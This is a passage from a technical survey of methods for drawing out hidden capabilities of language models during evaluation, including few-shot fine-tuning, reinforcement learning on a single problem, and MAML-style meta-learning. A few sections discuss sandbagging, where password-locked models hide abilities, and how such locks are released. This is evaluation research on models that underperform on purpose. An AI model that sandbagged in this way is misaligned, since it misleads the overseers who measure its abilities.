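In 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. Each model had to learn an invented language from between 1 and 1,024 sample strings, with no instructions. The researchers then tested whether the model gave valid strings a higher probability than strings that a single edit had made ungrammatical. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and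 1 is perfect.

With enough strings, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, it averaged 0.78 for Qwen models and 0.59 for Llama-3 models. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning did better in most models, and in-context learning came close in a few, including Mistral-7B. On languages with altered grammar rules, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only on the language closest to the original.

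In Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning did worst when the language used tokens that were rare in the model's original training data, while fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. Ghosh and colleagues trained all the weights and used only models without instruction training, so LoRA or a modern chat model might give different results.

These comparisons don't show which method is better at finding latent abilities. Both recent studies used invented material to stop models from relying on what they already knew, so they measure how well a model learns something new, whereas an evaluator usually wants to know whether the model already has a skill. A failure of either method is therefore weak evidence that the ability is missing.

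### Training only a few weights

Results on more familiar tasks vary just as much. *Optimization-Inspired Few-Shot Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from a theory that a model reading examples in its prompt internally carries out something like gradient descent. In this theory, each attention layer, which combines information from different places in the text, makes one step. Gao and colleagues train only the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, which they interpret as adjusting the size of these steps. In a model with 7 billion parameters, they train 0.27 million, about half as many as in the smallest LoRA adapter they tried.

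They also add two penalties to the ordinary loss L:

$$\Psi = L+\lambda_1\sum_{t}\frac{\lVert Z_{t+1}-Z_t\rVert}{\lVert Z_t-Z_{t-1}\rVert}+\lambda_2\sum_t S_t$$

Z stands for the model's internal signals after layer t. The first penalty is large when a layer changes the signals much more than the previous layer did. S measures how strongly a layer reacts to small random disturbances, so the second penalty favours solutions that don't depend on tiny details of the few examples. The two λ values set the weight of each penalty.

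These are some of their results on Llama2-7B, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Task | Zero-shot | In-context learning | LoRA, rank 16 | Gao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question (TREC) | 50.0% | 77.3 ± 4.4% | 33.7 ± 23.2% | 85.9 ± 1.9% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 51.4% | 52.6 ± 3.1% | 72.2 ± 14.5% | 88.4 ± 4.8% |
| Emotion in dialogue (EmoC) | 41.8% | 75.5 ± 1.6% | 59.0 ± 17.7% | 76.6 ± 2.4% |
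| Topic (DBPedia) | 72.0% | 96.6 ± 0.5% | 95.2 ± 0.4% | 97.7 ± 0.5% |

An evaluator who used only LoRA on TREC would have reported an adapted score 16 points below the zero-shot score. On Subj, in-context learning alone would have put the model close to chance, while the new method reached 88.4%.

Gao and colleagues blame LoRA's poor and variable results on overfitting. That may be part of the explanation, but an adapter with fewer trainable parameters should overfit less, and the smallest one scored only 22.9% on TREC. Adding the two penalties raised its score to just 24.3%. Poorly chosen training settings could also have contributed, since LoRA matched full fine-tuning in Mosbach and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues list settings that allow 1,500 combinations for their own method and 36 for LoRA, so their method had many more chances to do well.

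### Training when nobody can demonstrate the answer

Sometimes an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but can't write one. For example, finding an input that crashes a program may take an expert days, while checking a proposed input takes seconds. The support set then consists of problems and a way of grading answers, and the model produces its own training examples.

The evaluator samples several answers to each problem from the model and grades them. In the simplest method, often called expert iteration, the evaluator fine-tunes the model on the correct answers with the ordinary loss, then repeats the process with the updated model. Because the model wrote these answers itself, training on them preserves its usual way of reasoning.

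Reinforcement learning uses the wrong answers as well. In a common version called GRPO, each answer gets a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The trainer compares it with the other answers to the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_r}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers the probability of those with a negative A. If two out of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong answer gets about −0.58.

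If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every A is zero, so the rewards have no effect on the weights. Expert iteration stalls for the same reason, because it has no correct answers to train on. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator samples 64 answers to each of ten problems. The chance that the 640 samples contain at least one success is

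$$1-(1-0.0001)^{640}\approx 0.06$$

Training never starts in about 94% of such attempts. The evaluator would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. Even then, a single success may not help much if the model guessed the final answer after faulty working.

A stalled reinforcement learning run is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. After 640 failures in a row, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.5%. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually worked on password-locked models but failed if the model's starting answers were bad enough. Evaluators can often avoid this problem by first fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, even mediocre ones, or by starting with easier problems.

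### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

The support set can be extremely small when the model already succeeds some of the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on one problem at a time. Training on a single geometry problem raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 74.4% at the best point in training. Training on 1,209 problems gave 75.2%.

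Another problem asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could do nearly all of it. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. Of 128 answers sampled from the untrained model, 57.8% were 12.7 and 6.3% were 12.8. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers at each training step, so about 64 answers in the first step would have matched the dataset's answer and earned a reward.

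Training on the sail problem, which is about wind pressure, raised the model's MATH500 score to 74.0%. Its score on the number theory questions rose from 24.2% to 79.0%, and on counting and probability from 31.6% to 63.2%. The sail problem involves neither subject, so the model must have already had most of that knowledge, and direct evaluation had seriously understated what it could do.

Some of the untrained model's errors were problems of format. On one test problem, it repeated the question, then wrote "Highlight" several times and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that for some training problems, most of the gain may come from correcting faults like this. They find that such corrections also account for much of the gain from the full training set, but that training on the sail problem brings improvement beyond them.

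A set of control runs helps to show what the reward contributed. Some of them used an entropy term, an addition to the loss that encourages the model to vary its output and contains no information about which answers are correct. These are the best MATH500 scores from training on the sail problem:

| Training | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Entropy term only, no reward | 63.4% |
| Reward for 12.8, no entropy term | 71.8% |
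| Full method, reward for 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Full method, reward for 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Full method, reward for 4 | 57.0% |
| Full method, reward for 929,725 | 64.4% |

The entropy term alone produced 27.4 of the 38.8 points gained by the full method, about 70%, so a large improvement was possible without telling the model whether any answer was right. The 70% isn't a reliable estimate of the share due to format, because reward without the entropy term also produced most of the gain.

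The runs with wrong answers support the same conclusion. In the run that rewarded the answer 4, the model sometimes gave that answer before training, so it could earn rewards and learned to give it. Its score still rose 21 points. In the run that rewarded 929,725, the model presumably almost never gave that answer, so it earned few or no rewards, and its score ended up close to that of the entropy-only run. An evaluator who sees a large gain from reinforcement learning should therefore repeat the training with a wrong answer or with no reward. If the score rises almost as much, the original gain is weak evidence of what the model learned from correct answers.

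The phrase "one training example" also leaves out some of the work. Wang and colleagues ranked the problems by first training the model on all 1,209 of them and measuring how much its accuracy on each one varied. The ranking did not matter much, since training on the last-ranked problem still gave 72.2%. The main exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset, which gave 54.0%, and one that was too hard for the model, which gave 45.0%.

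The training was also long, and the best result on the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million sampled answers. By then the model's written solutions to that problem mixed correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, while its solutions to test problems were still readable. Overfitting to the training example had not spoiled the test score. Harding and Sharadin argue that success after very little computation suggests an existing ability, but their argument is weaker here because the run used a lot of computation, even though it used very little data.

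Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, went from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 with the sail problem and to 49.4% with two problems. Training on all 1,209 problems gave only 43.2%. The Qwen model's gain of nearly 40 points therefore reflects how badly direct evaluation had measured that model as much as it reflects the power of a single example.

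## Meta-learning a starting point for adaptation

Fine-tuning starts from the weights produced by the model's earlier training, which may be a poor starting point. In optimisation-based meta-learning, a developer trains the starting weights so that a few gradient steps are enough for a new task. This could raise the adapted model's score where ordinary fine-tuning leaves it too low, but the adaptation would then no longer start from the released model's weights.

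### The two loops of MAML

The best-known method is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced it for image recognition, curve fitting and simulated robots. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a few tasks from a large collection and splits each task's examples into a support set S and a query set Q.
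2. For each task i, the trainer starts from the shared weights θ and takes a gradient step on the support set. This inner loop gives adapted weights θ′.
3. The trainer measures the loss of each set of adapted weights on that task's query set.
4. The trainer changes θ to lower the sum of these query losses and throws the adapted weights away. This is the outer loop.

In symbols, with inner step size α and outer step size β:

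$$\theta'_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{S}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{Q}(\theta'_i)$$

The outer loop measures the model's performance only after it has adapted from θ. After training, the developer tests the learned starting point on tasks that were not in the collection. In one of Finn and colleagues' image tests, each task is to tell apart five kinds of object after seeing one or five pictures of each. The test tasks use 24 kinds that don't appear in training.

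The simplest MAML experiment uses sine waves. Each task is one wave with its own amplitude and phase, and a small network must predict the whole wave from a few points on it. After MAML training, fine-tuning on five points was enough. When all the points were in one half of the range, the network still got the other half roughly right, so it had learned that the curves repeat. A network pretrained on all the waves in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the same points overfitted badly.

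In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) explain the difference using a slightly altered version of this problem. The waves average to zero everywhere across all possible phases, so ordinary training on all of them teaches a network to output a flat line. The meta-learned network also outputs roughly a flat line before adaptation, so a direct test could hardly distinguish the two, but its internal features allow it to fit any of the waves after a few training steps.

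### The outer gradient

In the outer loop, the trainer needs to know how the query loss responds to a change in θ, and that change also affects the inner step. Suppose the trainer nudges θ by a small amount δ. The adapted weights move by δ as well, but the gradient in the inner step is now slightly different, by Hδ. Here H is the Hessian of the support loss, a table of second derivatives that records how each part of the gradient responds to a change in each weight. The adapted weights therefore move by

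$$\delta-\alpha H\delta=(I-\alpha H)\,\delta$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The query loss changes in proportion to this movement, and because H is symmetric, the outer gradient for one task is

$$\nabla_\theta L^{Q}(\theta')=(I-\alpha H)\,\nabla L^{Q}(\theta')$$

The gradient on the right is the ordinary gradient of the query loss, taken at the adapted weights. The factor in front of it measures how much a small change to the starting weights changes the adapted weights. The inner step cancels most of that change where the support loss curves steeply, so the starting point matters little there, but it preserves almost all of the change where the loss is nearly straight. If the inner loop has several steps, each one contributes its own factor, and the full gradient uses their product.

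### First-order MAML and Reptile

First-order MAML leaves out the factor. It treats the inner step as a fixed shift, so the trainer computes the query gradient at the adapted weights and applies it directly to the starting weights. Finn and colleagues tested both versions and suggest that most of MAML's benefit comes from taking the gradient after adaptation rather than from the second derivatives.

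Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, leaves out the query loss as well. For each task, it takes k ordinary gradient steps and then moves the start part of the way, by a fraction ε, towards the weights it reached:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\,(\theta'-\theta)$$

With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training, which lowers the average loss over all the tasks. With two or more steps, each gradient after the first is computed at weights that earlier steps have changed, so the update includes some information about the curvature of the loss.

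Nichol and colleagues analyze MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile for small steps that each use a different batch of examples from the same task. On average, all three methods move the starting point in a combination of two directions. The first lowers the average loss, as joint training does. The second makes the gradients from different batches of a task agree more closely, so that a step on one batch also helps with the others. This agreement allows a model to learn from a few examples and do well on the rest. With two batches per task, the weight on the second direction relative to the first is 2α for MAML, α for first-order MAML and α/2 for Reptile. All three ratios grow with the number of inner steps.

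### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight x shows the effect of these differences. Task A has the loss 0.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. Task B has the loss 1.5(x − 4)², which is lowest at x = 4. At the same distance from the minimum, task B's loss is three times task A's. The gradients are x and 3(x − 4), and the second derivatives are 1 and 3. For simplicity, each task uses the same loss for its support and query sets.

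Joint training settles at x = 3, where the two gradients cancel. This point is closer to B's optimum because an error of the same size adds more loss on B than on A.

Now let the model take one inner step of size 0.25 before the test. On task A, x becomes 0.75x, which closes a quarter of the distance to the answer. On task B, the same step closes three quarters of the distance. The total loss after adapting is

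$$0.5\,(0.75x)^2+1.5\,\big(0.25(x-4)\big)^2$$

which is lowest at x = 1. Since one step repairs most of an error on B, MAML puts the start close to A, where adaptation is slow.

First-order MAML stops at x = 2. From there, the inner step leads to 1.5 on task A and 3.5 on task B, where the query gradients are 1.5 and −1.5. These cancel, so x doesn't change. Full MAML multiplies the gradients by their factors, which are 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 for A and 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 for B. The resulting values, 1.125 and −0.375, have a positive sum, so MAML keeps moving x down towards 1.

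| Method | Settles at | Total loss before adapting | Total loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| Reptile, one inner step | 3 | 6 | 2.625 |
| Reptile, two inner steps | about 2.73 | about 6.15 | about 2.24 |
| First-order MAML | 2 | 8 | 1.5 |
| MAML | 1 | 14 | 1.125 |

The order of the methods reverses between the last two columns. Under direct evaluation, the loss at x = 1 is more than twice the loss at x = 3, but after one step of training from each point, starting at x = 1 gives less than half the loss of starting at x = 3.

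The best starting point also depends on how the model will adapt. If the inner step is tiny, MAML settles near 3, like joint training. If the step size is 1/3, a single step solves task B exactly from any starting point, so MAML moves to A's answer at 0. An evaluator who adapts the model differently from the developer's inner loop may therefore benefit less from the meta-learned start. The match need not be exact, though. Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave network to adapt in one step and found that it kept improving over several.

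*A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the error in first-order MAML's outer gradient as irreducible, so more training would not take first-order MAML from 2 to 1. The paper also says that the size of Reptile's error is unclear in general.

### What the shortcuts cost in practice

On real networks, the shortcuts can lose very little accuracy. Finn and colleagues report that, given one picture of each of five kinds of object from the MiniImagenet dataset, MAML scored 48.7% and first-order MAML scored 48.1%, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. An ordinary fine-tuning baseline scored 28.9%, and guessing would give 20%. Leaving out the second derivatives made the network computation about a third faster. Finn and colleagues suggest that networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, so most second derivatives are close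 to zero and the missing factor is close to the identity. The one-weight example, by contrast, was designed to have large curvature.

Nichol and colleagues got 50.0% with Reptile on the same test. But on a harder test, telling apart 20 handwritten characters from one drawing of each, MAML scored 95.8%, while first-order MAML and Reptile both scored about 89.4%. Nichol and colleagues ran first-order MAML with settings chosen for full MAML, so better tuning might close some of that gap.

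For all the MAML and Reptile scores above, the network classified a task's test images together, and one of its layers shared statistics between them. When Reptile classified each image separately, its MiniImagenet score fell from 50.0% to 47.1%. An evaluator using meta-learning should therefore have the model classify test items one at a time, or at least test them the same way before and after adapting.

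The examples in the outer loop also have to be new. When Nichol and colleagues let the final batch overlap with the batches the model had just trained on, first-order MAML got much worse, and changing the outer step size didn't help. They suggest that once a model has taken a few steps on an example, that example's gradient provides little useful information. Reptile was not sensitive to the overlap.

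### Why language models make this expensive

The networks in those experiments had only a few layers. With a language model, the first difficulty is memory, because each task in a batch has its own adapted weights. Sinha, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *MAML-en-LLM*, estimate that training on k tasks at once takes k + 2 times the memory of the model, compared with twice for ordinary fine-tuning. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, four tasks would need 96 gigabytes instead of 32, not counting the optimiser's state. Processing the tasks one after another would require only one adapted copy at a time, since the outer gradient is a sum over tasks, but the second derivatives would still have to be computed.

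A full Hessian for 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so nobody computes one. MAML only needs the product of H with one vector v, the query gradient. That product is the rate at which the support gradient changes as the weights move along v:

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L^{S}(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L^{S}(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

for a very small ε. Standard software gets the exact value from one extra backward pass through the model. To do this, it has to keep the intermediate results of the inner step in memory, and it needs them for every inner step if there are several.

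With low-rank adapters, the original weights stay fixed, so all tasks can share one copy of them. Only the adapter needs a separate version for each task, and only its weights need second derivatives. Activations still take up as much memory as before, so the total memory saving is less than the adapter's small size suggests.

### Using the prompt as the inner loop

Another way to avoid these costs is to let the model adapt by reading. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning*, build prompts that contain an instruction I, a few worked examples S of a task and one new item x. They then fine-tune the model to give the right answer y, over many tasks T:

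$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{T}\sum_{(x,y)}\log p_\theta\left(y\mid I_T,\,S_T,\,x\right)$$

The inner loop is the model processing the examples. This doesn't change its weights, so there are no adapted copies to store and no second derivatives to compute. After training, an evaluator gives the model a new task by putting the task's examples in the prompt. MetaICL, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2022, works nearly the same way but without written instructions.

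Sinha and colleagues argue that both methods are really multi-task fine-tuning with examples added to the prompts, because neither has a separate adaptation step. This is partly a question of terminology, since the loss still measures how well the model handles a new item after seeing examples of the task, as MAML's outer loop does.

Chen and colleagues compared several methods, using five examples of each new task. The scores below for the two BERT models are the percentage of facts for which the model's first choice among 21,000 words was right. The scores for the two GPT-2 models are AUC scores on yes-or-no questions about texts, written as percentages, so 50 is equivalent to guessing.

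| Method | BERT-Base | BERT-Large | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the original model | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| First-order MAML | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Multi-task training, then fine-tuning | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat first-order MAML by about 3 points on the facts and 5 on the yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues think this is because in-context tuning builds on pretrained language models' existing ability to continue patterns. Training on many tasks without meta-learning and then fine-tuning on the five examples (third row) also beat first-order MAML on every model. Nichol and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that joint training followed by fine-tuning would remain a strong baseline. Sinha and colleagues object that Chen and colleagues used only the first-order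 version of MAML, with one task per update, so a more careful run might have done better.

Compared with prompting the original model, in-context tuning also cut the variance caused by the order of the examples by 68% on the facts and 83% on the yes-or-no questions. It cut the variance caused by the choice of examples by 56% and 40%, respectively. An evaluator who averages over several support sets would therefore need fewer of them to reach the same precision.

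### Full MAML on GPT-2

Sinha and colleagues were among the first to train a general language model with MAML's second derivatives. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million weights and was already old in 2024, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The data came from 142 tasks in the public collections CrossFit and UnifiedQA, and the prompts contained worked examples, as in MetaICL. Training took about 12 hours on eight processors, compared with 5 hours for MetaICL.

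They then adapted each model to kinds of task it had not seen, with one pass over 16 training items. These are four of the seven combinations of training and test tasks, with MAML using either one or four tasks per update:

| Training tasks and test tasks | MetaICL | MAML, one task | MAML, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, then other classification | 38.2 | 42.9 | 41.1 |
| Other tasks, then classification | 40.5 | 34.1 | 33.4 |
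| Other tasks, then whether one sentence follows from another | 80.2 | 83.8 | 66.2 |
| Other tasks, then recognising paraphrases | 61.8 | 32.8 | 34.1 |

MAML's macro-F1 scores on paraphrase are close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer on a balanced yes-or-no task.

Sinha and colleagues count five wins out of seven for MAML over MetaICL, but each time they use whichever version of MAML did better. Taken separately, the one-task version wins four and the four-task version wins three. Picking the better version each time introduces the same bias as choosing settings on the query set. In a second set of runs, the model predicted the question from each possible answer instead of the answer from the question. Both versions of MAML then won five out of seven, and the failure on paraphrases disappeared, so MAML's success depended heavily on the details of the setup.

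The gradient steps on the new task contributed little to the final scores. In the third row of the table, the one-task version had already scored 80.6 before adapting, and MetaICL 78.9. The 16 steps used a very low learning rate, so they may have been too small to show what the MAML starting point could do. Sinha and colleagues also warn that training was unstable and extremely sensitive to the learning rate.

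### Meta-learning only the adapters

Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, apply meta-learning to two much larger models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Their method is Bayesian, which here means that the adapters use a mean and a variance to describe a range of plausible values for each weight, instead of giving a single number. One set of adapters describes the shared weights θ, and another describes the weights φ for the current task. Each set needs one pair of thin matrices for the means and one for the variances, making four pairs in total.

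For each task, the trainer takes five gradient steps on the task's adapters and one on the shared adapters. The trainer then resets the task's adapters to the shared values and moves on to the next task. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q}\left[-\log p(D\mid\phi)\right]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi\mid\theta)\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

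The first part is the ordinary loss on the task's data D, averaged over the plausible weights q(φ). KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second part grows as the task's weights move away from the shared ones, and the third grows as the shared weights move away from a range fixed in advance. β sets the strength of these two penalties. A language model has so many weights that the penalties would outweigh the loss on the data if β were 1, so Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.00000001. This gave 75.2% accuracy on one group of tasks, compared with 64.5% when β was 1. A far smaller β, which almost removes the penalties, gave 60.6%.

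The tasks use the same adapters one at a time, so memory use does not grow with the number of tasks. Peak memory was only 7.6% higher than for ordinary LoRA training.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 34 classification tasks and tested it on 15 others. For each new task, they updated the model with five gradient steps on small batches and then tested it on the remaining items. They compared their method with Reptile and with two kinds of LoRA training that involve no meta-learning. One mixed all the training tasks, and the other took five steps on one task before moving to the next. In a separate experiment, they trained the model on other kinds of task and tested it on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another.

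| Method | Llama3, classification | Qwen2, classification | Llama3, inference | Qwen2, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 60.5% | 57.6% | 69.3% |
| LoRA, tasks mixed | 71.6% | 66.3% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
| LoRA, one task at a time | 74.5% | 69.6% | 75.5% | 79.1% |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 72.9% | 83.3% | 82.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 75.2% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Most of the improvement over the original model came simply from training on related tasks. For Llama3 on classification, LoRA with one task at a time reached 74.5%, which is better than Reptile and within a point of the new method. That is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' statement that the meta-learning methods were clearly more accurate on these tasks. The new method's advantage is larger on Qwen2, at 4.5 points over the better LoRA baseline. On inference, both meta-learning methods beat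 both baselines with both models, and Reptile, which is much simpler than the new method, did about as well.

The original Llama3's score of 26.1% is probably a poor measure of its knowledge. None of these tasks offered more than four options and many offered two, so guessing would score at least that much. The model may have failed to answer in the expected form, in which case some of the 49-point gain came only from correcting the format.

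Zhang and colleagues used validation items from the 15 test tasks to choose the best saved copy of each model, and they also chose β on these tasks. By Perez and colleagues' standard, this is tuned rather than true few-shot learning.

Gradient steps and worked examples in the prompt can be combined. Adding the new method to MetaICL raised Llama3's score on the same classification tasks from 71.0% to 77.4%, and Qwen2's from 72.2% to 77.2%. The benefit did not always carry over to subjects far from the training tasks. After the same training on general classification tasks, adding the new method raised Qwen2's score on chemistry questions from 53.4% to 58.4%, but Llama3's only from 55.0% to 55.5%.

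### Meta-learning during pretraining

All of these language-model experiments began with a pretrained model. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining*, Africa, Weiss and colleagues (2025) instead used first-order MAML during pretraining. They trained four models, with 11, 65, 181 and 570 million weights, alternating ordinary next-word prediction with short meta-learning episodes.

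An episode needs no labelled data. The trainer picks 32 words, collects four sentences containing each one, and hides the word in each sentence. The model must identify which of the 32 words is missing. These sentences form the support set, which the trainer uses in the inner loop to adapt only a small extra network on top of the model. The outer loop then updates the model based on how well it does on other sentences with the same words hidden.

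Africa and colleagues compared the results with those of ordinary models of the same design after 6,000 training steps. They fine-tuned each model to find the names of people, places and organisations in text, and scored it by F1, which combines the share of names it found with the share of its answers that were right. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words.

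| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, with MAML | Relative change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 786.9 | 422.4 | −3.0% |
| 65 million | 80.3 | 113.8 | 0.0% |
| 181 million | 77.9 | 78.6 | +2.3% |
| 570 million | 49.9 | 66.6 | +4.8% |

The last column is for full fine-tuning in languages that had their own training data. Africa and colleagues describe the overall effect as a gain of 2 to 3 points in F1 for the two larger models. But the table they draw on gives relative changes, and they put average F1 at 0.35 or less. A relative gain of 4.8% on 0.35 is less than 2 points, so the real improvement may be smaller than they describe. For Tagalog and Cebuano, which had no training data of their own, their results for the largest model conflict. It gains 8.1% from MAML under full fine-tuning in one summary and loses 8.0% in a more detailed one.

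Much as in the one-weight example, meta-learning left the largest model worse at predicting text, which is what a direct test would measure, but somewhat better after fine-tuning. The smallest model did the opposite, with much better perplexity and a slightly lower F1 after fine-tuning. Africa and colleagues suggest that this kind of meta-learning only works above a certain model size, but their largest model is less than a tenth the size of Llama3-8B.

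## What a score from a meta-learned start shows

A meta-learned start can raise the score a model reaches after a few training steps. The higher score is useful to an evaluator only if it is evidence about the released model. No published study seems to have tested optimisation-based meta-learning on models whose hidden ability was known, such as password-locked models, so the cases for and against using it to measure ability rest on argument and indirect evidence.

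### Why a better start might recover more

Few-shot fine-tuning can miss an ability when the training goes badly. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7B scored 16 points lower on one task after LoRA fine-tuning than it did zero-shot, although it did the task well with another method. A better starting point might bring out more of an ability with the same 16 examples.

*MetaPrompting* (2022), an early example, meta-learns the starting values of soft prompts, which are lists of trainable numbers that replace a written instruction. Soft prompts are sensitive to these values, and the meta-learned ones gave better and faster adaptation on four few-shot benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tested models with at most 900 million weights. They conjecture that people may broadly underestimate what larger models such as GPT-3 can learn from a few examples, because nobody had trained those models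 directly to do this.

Meta-learning might also help when examples are scarce. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on demonstrations of the tested task was the most effective way to bring out abilities that models were hiding. But good demonstrations of open-ended work such as research may be impossible to produce, and demonstrations from another model can disrupt a reasoning model's own style. An evaluator with only three demonstrations of the target task may have thousands of examples of other tasks, which meta-learning can use. However, in the same study, training the models to comply with harmful requests did not bring out the hidden abilities, so training on something other than the tested task doesn't always help.

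A further reason is the way some models hide an ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that the lock in fine-tuned password-locked models has a threshold. When they moved one internal signal towards an honest reference value, accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the signal crossed the threshold. If gradient steps release the lock in a similar way, a training run that stops just short of the threshold would show no gain. A slightly better start could then make a large difference, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

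### Why the ability may come from the training

Harding and Sharadin's point that fine-tuning produces a second model applies more strongly to a meta-learned start. In ordinary few-shot fine-tuning, an evaluator can argue that 16 examples are too few to teach a model much. Zhang and colleagues, however, meta-trained their models on about 68,000 labelled items before showing them any example of a new task, so the small support set no longer limits what the models could have learned.

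Suppose a model has never encountered a letter-shifting cipher, and its meta-training tasks include shifts of one, two, four and five places. A single example of a three-place shift may be enough for it to score almost perfectly, even though the released model couldn't do the task. The earlier argument about French vocabulary still holds if none of the meta-training tasks contained French.

In an extreme case, Finn and colleagues' sine-wave network adapted quickly to new waves after meta-training, although it had learned nothing about waves before it. Fast adaptation alone therefore can't show that a model had an ability before meta-training.

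Results from language models are similar. Chen and colleagues excluded tasks similar to the test tasks from their training collection of yes-or-no questions. Even so, ordinary multi-task training raised GPT-2 Large's AUC from 51.0 to 66.3 before the model saw any examples of the new tasks. Fine-tuning on five examples then raised it to 69.4, so 15.3 of the 18.4 points gained came before adaptation. Much of that earlier gain may have come from practice at answering yes-or-no questions.

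A score from a meta-learned start can also underestimate what the model can do. In the same study, GPT-2 Large scored lower after first-order MAML with five examples than after multi-task training with none. The outer loop may be unstable, or training on other subjects may make the model forget part of the target skill. An evaluator should therefore always run ordinary few-shot fine-tuning as well.

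### Controls for the two explanations

One control is to repeat the meta-training on tasks unrelated to the target. For a chemistry test, these could be film reviews, grammar and geography. If the adapted score stays high, the training tasks probably did not teach the model chemistry. If it falls to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, the related tasks may have taught chemistry, or the unrelated ones may have given a poor start for learning it. The unrelated tasks should also differ from the test in format, since four-option geography questions still give practice for four-option chemistry questions.

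Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They meta-trained models on general classification tasks, then tested them on legal questions with worked examples in the prompt. Adding their method to MetaICL raised Llama3's accuracy from 77.1% to 79.5% and Qwen2's from 75.7% to 78.3%. These gains are consistent with a better starting point, but they are small, and the experiment had no reference score for the models' legal ability.

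Ordinary multi-task training on the same data shows how much of a gain comes simply from training on the tasks. If it does as well as meta-learning after adaptation, the two loops added nothing and the evaluator can use the simpler method. This control doesn't show whether the training taught the skill, since both methods used the same tasks. The two methods should also use the same amount of computation. Full MAML's steps each require more computation because they involve second derivatives, so comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps could give MAML an advantage.

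Zhang and colleagues found that meta-learning helped slightly on multiple-choice questions that test knowledge. Llama3 scored 71.8% as released, 76.1% after multi-task LoRA training and 77.7% with Reptile. Qwen2 scored 77.5%, 77.5% and 79.0%, in the same order. Multi-task training did not raise Qwen2's score, perhaps because the original model already handled these questions well.

Evaluators can also apply the whole procedure to a weaker model known to lack the skill. If its score rises a lot, the procedure is teaching the skill. A small rise is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a weaker model may also learn more slowly. A better comparison would be a model of similar general ability whose developer kept the subject out of its training data, but few evaluators have access to one.

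### Reading an invented set of scores

Suppose a test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The evaluator trains each model on the same 16 examples for the same number of steps. The scores below are invented.

| Starting point | Before the 16 examples | After the 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 35% | 50% |
| Multi-task training, related tasks | 45% | 58% |
| Meta-learning, related tasks | 44% | 66% |
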